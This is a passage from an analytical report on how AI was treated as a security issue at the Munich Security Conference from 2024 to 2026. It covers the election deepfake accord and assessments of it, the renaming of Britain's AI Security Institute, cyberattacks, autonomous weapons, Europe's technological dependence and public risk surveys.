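The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is the fullest outside assessment. Its staff compared the eight commitments with what each company had reported in replies to Warner, in progress statements and in response to the center's own request in December 2024, which 12 companies answered. They rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported, and kept each company's best rating from the three occasions. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments.

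These scores measure what companies reported more than what they did. The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true, which favours companies that describe their work well. It also counted a missing report as failure, and its *Appendix* (2025) attributes 65.5% of the "not met" ratings to companies that submitted no report. Some of the submitted reports gave little detail. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe their work. Google was more specific, listing election information panels and a €25 million contribution to fact-checking and media literacy.

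On the day companies signed the accord, Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) dismissed it as more "empty promises", and the Brennan Center soon called the commitments "entirely unenforceable". Nick Clegg of Meta answered that each company had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant as a "straitjacket". Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, offered a better defence in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). It accepted the criticisms as valid but argued that they missed the point, because nobody had a complete solution and no government could have put binding global rules in place before the 2024 elections.

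That is a good reason for choosing a voluntary pledge, but not for omitting a common reporting form, which the 20 companies could have agreed on quickly. They could have recorded how many fakes they found and how long they took to respond without waiting for any legislature.

### Few harmful fakes, for several possible reasons

The feared wave of deepfakes did not arrive in 2024. In the analysis *AI-pocalypse Now?*, which the Munich Security Conference (2024) published that October, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler judged that AI had so far had a negligible effect on the year's elections. They found worrying cases, including a China-based operation that used deepfake videos in Taiwan's election. But in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, politicians mostly used AI openly, for example to address voters in languages they did not speak. In Britain, only a handful of AI-made items went viral.

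Carr and Köhler also compared election results with opinion polls and saw no clear sign that AI had swung an election. This comparison is too coarse to detect a fake that moved one voter in a hundred, because a shift that small is within the polls' normal error. They wrote before the US presidential election, but researchers interviewed for PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* thought AI's influence there was also muted.

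This does not show that the accord prevented the fakes. Carr and Köhler give four explanations, and only the first includes the accord, alongside new laws and the prosecution of those behind the New Hampshire calls. The others are that campaigns feared for their reputations, that most voters have firm preferences and distrust what they see, and that propagandists already had cheaper methods, such as misleading edits of real footage. They call the companies' efforts under the accord "somewhat piecemeal" but think those efforts probably made effective fakes harder to produce. This is plausible, but they offer no measurement, and the conference that published their analysis also coordinates the accord.

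Several signatories had also started their main measures before the signing. Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes provenance data, in 2019, and Meta had required advertisers to disclose AI content since January 2024. The accord may have sped up some companies' work. Showing that it reduced the number of fakes would require comparing the signatories' tools with those of non-signatories such as Midjourney, or counting the attempts the companies blocked. The progress statements contain no such data.

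### After the accord expired

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. The conference brought signatories and officials together in Rio de Janeiro that November, and in February 2025 it co-hosted a roundtable in Munich where 25 people discussed the accord and its future. By the 2026 US midterm elections, each company was following its own rules.

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared AI companies' election policies. OpenAI put C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark into its images, offered a public tool to check for them, and banned mass-produced campaign messaging. Google applied SynthID across its generators. Microsoft, which had done much to promote the accord, did not appear to have updated its election commitments by June, and xAI had no clear election policy.

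Warner tried to revive the effort in March 2026 with letters to 17 companies, this time including Midjourney and xAI. His office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) calls the voluntary efforts "imperfect" and no substitute for a comprehensive federal law, which the United States still lacked. Warner's requests were much more concrete than the accord, and included rapid-response channels for journalists and a public database of fakes that break platform rules.

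Some states have passed their own laws. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in 2026, makes part of the accord a legal duty by requiring companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and provide free detection tools. Early results were disappointing. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for the labels, so companies appear to have adopted labelling faster than detection.

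The Brennan Center also tested AI tools between February and August 2026 and found that every one would create election fakes. Most chatbots failed to recognise fakes, even ones they had made themselves. In one case a tool from the video and image company Runway replaced the ballots in a requested fraud scene with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back when asked. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the researchers repeated the test on six image generators in October, only OpenAI had clearly improved, with ChatGPT now answering prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Yet later that month NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced false images of midterm candidates in 80% of its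 tests. Both findings may be right, because the prompts differed and a safeguard against one kind of fake may do little against another.

Many of the fakes in 2026 came from political campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in the midterm cycle, most of which did not disclose this to voters (Raw Story, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*, 2026). Spending on such advertisements passed $137 million, and the great majority came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes (Walker, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, 2026). Many ran on television, where the accord's promises about online platforms would not have applied even if they had still been in force.

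## What kind of security problem was AI in Munich in 2025 and 2026?

The companies behind the AI Elections Accord had treated AI as a source of deception. At the next two conferences, speakers linked it to a much wider range of dangers, including bioweapons, fraud and Europe's reliance on American chips. They did so mostly in side events, and they rarely discussed whether people could lose control of AI.

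### A new name for Britain's AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Its scientists test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, its mandate also included social harms, according to eWeek.

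The renamed institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, according to the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The team's subjects would include the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also assess advanced models with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added that it would test models from any country, "open or closed". The government would share the results with allies but not with the public.

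The government also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that his department was dealing with these matters through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects against discrimination. He did not promise that those programmes would test the most advanced models, which is the institute's speciality.

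Ministers presented all this as continuity. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and UK Parliament's written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) says the team had always had these priorities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to keep working with the institute. The same press release announced a partnership between Anthropic and the government, so Amodei had an interest in supporting the institute.

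Reporters saw a bigger change but disagreed about its direction. eWeek called it a significant departure from the original mandate. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role that added fraud and child abuse material to the more existential risks. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described a narrower role and connected it with Britain's refusal that week to sign a pact on "open, inclusive and ethical AI" at a summit in Paris. The two readings are compatible, since the institute took on crime and gave up social harms. The claim that nothing changed is harder to accept, although the tests for dangerous abilities probably continued much as before.

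Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the new name as a move towards American policy. The article appeared the evening before the announcement, so the American influence it described cannot have come from anything said in Munich.

### Vance's attack on the policing of misinformation

JD Vance, the US vice president, spoke on the main stage on the same day as Kyle's announcement. The audience had expected to hear about Ukraine and defence spending, according to *JD Vance attacks Europe on immigration, free speech in Munich speech* (Bruton, 2025), but Vance talked mostly about free speech and migration. He accused "old, entrenched interests" in Europe of hiding behind "ugly, Soviet-era words" such as misinformation and disinformation because they disliked other people's opinions, according to the text published in *Munich Security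 Conference 2025 Speech by JD Vance and Selected Reactions* (Franke, 2025).

Vance's main example was Romania, which had annulled a presidential election after its intelligence services suspected Russian interference online. Vance said it was wrong for Russia to buy social media advertising to influence voters, but he argued that a democracy "wasn't very strong to begin with" if a few hundred thousand dollars of such advertising could destroy it.

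Vance's Munich speech did not mention AI, though he had argued against heavy AI regulation at the Paris summit a few days earlier. But it challenged the politicians who had welcomed the AI Elections Accord in 2024. They had assumed that deceptive content was a threat to democracy, while Vance thought the greater threat came from governments that police it. This is a serious objection to removing opinions that officials consider false. It is a much weaker objection to removing a cloned voice that tells people not to vote, and Vance did not discuss such cases.

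### Civilians and biased data

That evening the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich held an official side event on AI and the protection of civilians. According to TUM IEAI (2025), Hichem Khadhraoui of the Center for Civilians in Conflict described how people in Ukraine live with AI-enabled drones every day. Such civilians usually have no say in whether they encounter these systems.

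Eirini Ntoutsi, a professor at the German armed forces' university in Munich, explained that the technical risk comes from how developers train a system. Their data may be out of date or generated by AI, and they have to decide which goal the system should optimise. The system's decisions can then be both skewed and hard to understand. On the day Britain's security institute ruled out work on bias, a panel in the same city treated bias as a danger to people in war zones. A model that mistakes certain civilians for fighters is surely a security problem, and its cause may be the kind of skewed data that discrimination researchers study.

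Christoph Lütge, the institute's director, suggested borrowing from the ethical frameworks for self-driving cars. The comparison helps with testing and with informing users, but an enemy will constantly try to fool a weapon, which few people do to a car. Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, doubted that this was the time for new frameworks and wanted experts to go into the field and define acceptable military use there.

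### Cyberattacks

In 2026, technology companies talked mainly about cyberattacks. In *Resilience in the AI era*, Google's Kent Walker (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to automate gathering information about targets and to write highly realistic phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. Criminals used to need time to prepare a convincing message to one particular person, but with AI they can write thousands.

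Walker argued that defenders gain too. The Ukrainian start-up LetsData, for example, scans millions of news and social media posts for signs of organised propaganda. It once had to train a separate model for every language, platform and type of content, and AI has made the work much faster and cheaper. The example supports his claim, but he did not compare defenders' gains with attackers'. He also named NATO's training centre and the German armed forces among the users of Google's products, and called for faster government procurement, from which Google would profit.

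Brad Smith of Microsoft gave a similar assessment on a panel that Microsoft's media partner streamed from the conference. According to GZERO Media's *Security in a fragmented world* (2026), he said AI was speeding up both attack and defence and helping ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment. He thought governments had been "too timid" in response, and wanted them to identify attackers more reliably and impose consequences on them. He was asking governments for action more than money, which makes his proposal a little less self-serving than Walker's.

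### Deterrence and autonomous weapons

Punishing attackers is a form of deterrence, in which a country discourages an attack by convincing its enemy that attacking would bring more losses than gains. The enemy has to believe that the country will know whom to punish, but AI can make attacks harder to trace. AI can also leave leaders less time to decide, as nuclear weapons do.

The Technical University's institute devoted its 2026 side event to this problem. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University did not think AI made existing deterrence theory obsolete (TUM IEAI, 2026). She worried about more specific failures, including accidents and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. An officer may act on a false warning, for example, because the system has usually been right. An advantage of Kahn's approach is that governments can work on such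 failures one at a time, for instance by training officers to question the software.

Maryna Tymchenko of the company Blue Arrow Defense said that in war today, AI helps with navigation and identifying targets, while people make the final decision to use force. Tymchenko added that soldiers at the front strongly resist fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that an enemy might not share their scruples. The worry that restraint puts the restrained side at a disadvantage is an old one, and in 2018 campaigners in Munich answered it by calling for a treaty that would bind everyone. The 2026 panel discussed human oversight, shared standards and cooperation among allies, and the institute's account does not record anyone calling for a ban.

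Several panellists also warned against treating AI as a new nuclear arms race. Companies all over the world develop AI for ordinary commercial purposes, and inspectors would find it much harder to verify what AI a country has than to count its missiles, because a copy of a model fits on a hard drive.

### Dependence on foreign technology

In 2026, European leaders worried instead that they might not control the technology their countries run on. The fullest account comes from Xiao Qian, a deputy director at the Tsinghua University centre that had organised the earlier talks with American experts. In *Munich in the Age of AI*, Xiao (2026) argues that Europe depends on American firms for advanced chips, cloud computing and large AI models, and that it now sees this as a strategic weakness. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in Munich that Europe must reduce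 its dependence in digital technology, defence and energy. Emmanuel Macron of France and Keir Starmer of Britain made similar appeals.

The danger is that a foreign government could order its companies to cut off a service, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. A cutoff could stop a European army's software from working without anyone having attacked it.

Xiao writes that Europe and the United States aligned on AI safety in 2024, moved from safety to security in 2025 and then drifted apart as Europe sought autonomy. This oversimplifies 2024, when the main AI announcement in Munich came from companies and was about election fakes. Chinese observers also have some interest in emphasising a rift between Europe and Washington. But the leaders' statements were public, and the European Parliament had passed a non-binding resolution on technological dependence by a large majority that January,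 so the concern is real.

A group of companies, the Trusted Tech Alliance (2026), offered its own answer on 14 February. It named 15 members from ten countries, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and the arms maker Saab. Two days later, Microsoft (2026) listed 16, adding the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The members agreed on five principles covering corporate governance, secure development with independent assessment, oversight of suppliers, an open digital ecosystem, and respect for the law and data protection. Their most concrete promise is to use contractually binding security and quality assurances with suppliers.

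The companies called their practices "verifiable", but the announcement contains no deadline, named auditor or penalty. The 2024 accord had much the same weakness.

They also promised to follow the principles regardless of a supplier's nationality. This suits American cloud providers, whose European customers have started to ask whether they should buy from a European firm instead. A supplier's good conduct addresses only part of that concern, because even an American company that fully protects its customers' data has to obey American courts and export rules. Anthropic's statement in the announcement supported "American AI leadership", which may do little to reassure a European government that wants independence.

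### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, attended several AI side events between 10 and 13 February 2026. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, Jiang (2026) found that European and American experts agreed above all on the danger of non-state groups misusing advanced AI. They feared that such groups would use it for cyberattacks or terrorism, or to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

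They worried most about open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can do neither once it has published the model for download. Jiang acknowledged that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing safety evaluations, which put Chinese participants at a disadvantage in these debates.

The experts proposed dedicated channels between governments for AI crises and arrangements for companies to disclose or share information. If a criminal gang used AI to attack a power grid and the attack seemed to come from China, a direct line would let Beijing deny responsibility and offer evidence before the victim retaliated. But Jiang lists basic questions that nobody has settled, such as who would lead the response, who should receive a report, how soon, and what it should contain. Trust is another obstacle. On the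 Microsoft-sponsored panel, the political analyst Ian Bremmer said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. But Washington and Moscow set up their crisis line during the Cold War, so such a line does not require much trust.

### Loss of human control

Kyle gave the clearest warning about loss of control in either year. In his 2025 speech, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He also cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. These remarks took up only a few sentences of the speech, and the press release left them out, though Kyle repeated the point about risks from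 the models in his letter to the committee chair.

The published accounts of the 2026 sessions contain even less about AI systems that resist their operators. The deterrence panel discussed human control of weapons, but it was concerned with whether an officer has enough time and information to stop a machine that is working as designed. The experts Jiang heard were worried about malicious users, and Walker wrote about hackers. Xiao describes loss of control as a theme of the American debate on AI security but mentions no Munich session about it.

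Participants in closed roundtables, which leave little public record, may have discussed the risk of a model escaping its developers' control. Still, the subject fits the conference awkwardly because defence ministers and intelligence chiefs are used to threats from an enemy they can deter or arrest, and such a model need not have an enemy behind it.

### How prominent was AI in 2026?

The Next Web's *Munich 2026* (2026), published as the conference opened, argued that cyber risks and AI now sat "alongside tanks and treaties" on the agenda and that officials were discussing digital rules as matters of national security. The organisers did put competition over AI on the first day's main programme. But most of the article's examples concern cyberattacks or European autonomy in general, and it concedes that some of the panels were not formal conference sessions.

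Other previews emphasized different topics. Diplomatic Courier (2026) expected the main stage to concentrate on European security, the transatlantic alliance and regional conflicts, and UNRIC named transatlantic relations and global crises as the two dominant themes. The conference's yearly report treated AI as a major security challenge in 2019, but the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2026* (2026) is about political movements that would rather destroy institutions than reform them.

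These accounts are consistent if many side events covered AI but it had a modest place on the main stage, where leaders mostly raised it as part of Europe's independence. Nobody has published a count of sessions or speaking time that would settle the matter.

### Did the conference make AI a security issue?

Securitisation happens when somebody presents an issue as a security threat that justifies unusual measures, and an audience agrees. Diplomatic Courier listed the "securitization of technology" among the conference's topics for 2026.

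The conference does not seem to have driven this process for AI, because the idea mostly did not appear in Munich first. The British government had decided to rename its institute before Kyle spoke, and the European Parliament voted on technological dependence weeks before leaders discussed it at the conference.

The renaming also shows that the unusual measures have been limited so far. Governments typically keep test results from the public once they regard something as a security matter. Yet Kyle assured companies that the tests were "not a barrier to market access", and governments don't usually talk that way about a grave threat.

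Vance's speech is the best evidence on the other side. Xiao says the political turbulence that followed it was one reason Europe became more wary of American technology. If Xiao is right, a Munich speech that was not about AI helped turn Europe's purchases of chips and software into a security question. The organisers can take little credit for this, since Vance criticised them in the speech for excluding populist parties.

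The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) measures how people see 32 risks to their own country. The consultancy Kekst CNC surveyed 11,099 people online in November 2025, about 1,000 in each of the G7 countries and in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Respondents answered five questions about each risk, covering how great it was overall, whether it was growing, how much damage it would do, how soon it might come and how well prepared their country was. Kekst CNC weighted the answers equally and combined them into a score from 0 to 100.

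"Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" ranked 17th among the risks surveyed in the G7 countries, twelve places higher than in 2021. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) reports that it ranked 22nd of 33 in the November 2024 survey. In the other four countries it ranked 18th, five places higher than in 2021. Cyberattacks ranked first in the G7 and disinformation third, so people there were much more worried about two things that AI can make worse than about AI itself.

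Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy* describes AI's rise in the ranking as a surge in concern, but a ranking shows only how AI compares with other risks. Respondents in most countries rated the majority of risks as less serious than a year earlier, so AI could have climbed because worry about other risks fell faster. The category is also very broad, since one respondent may have thought of armed drones and another of losing a job to software. Few respondents can have followed the sessions in Munich. The index is decent evidence that AI has risen among the public's concerns, but no reason to think the conference caused this.

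### Plans for 2027

The organisers are giving technology more room in 2027, though mostly outside the main hall. On 12 and 13 February, the conference will hold the second edition of the event now called the MSC Frontier Tech Hub, in the chamber of commerce near the Bayerischer Hof. UnternehmerTUM, which co-hosts the event, says the first edition drew more than 800 guests to twelve panels and five closed roundtables. The hosts expect over 1,000 this time, about as many as attend the conference itself.

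The announced themes include AI and autonomous systems, sovereign digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, supply chains and space. The hosts have not yet published the programme. They say they want to bring founders, investors, industry and government together to form partnerships, so the guests will probably spend more time discussing how Europe can build and buy AI than how to restrain it.
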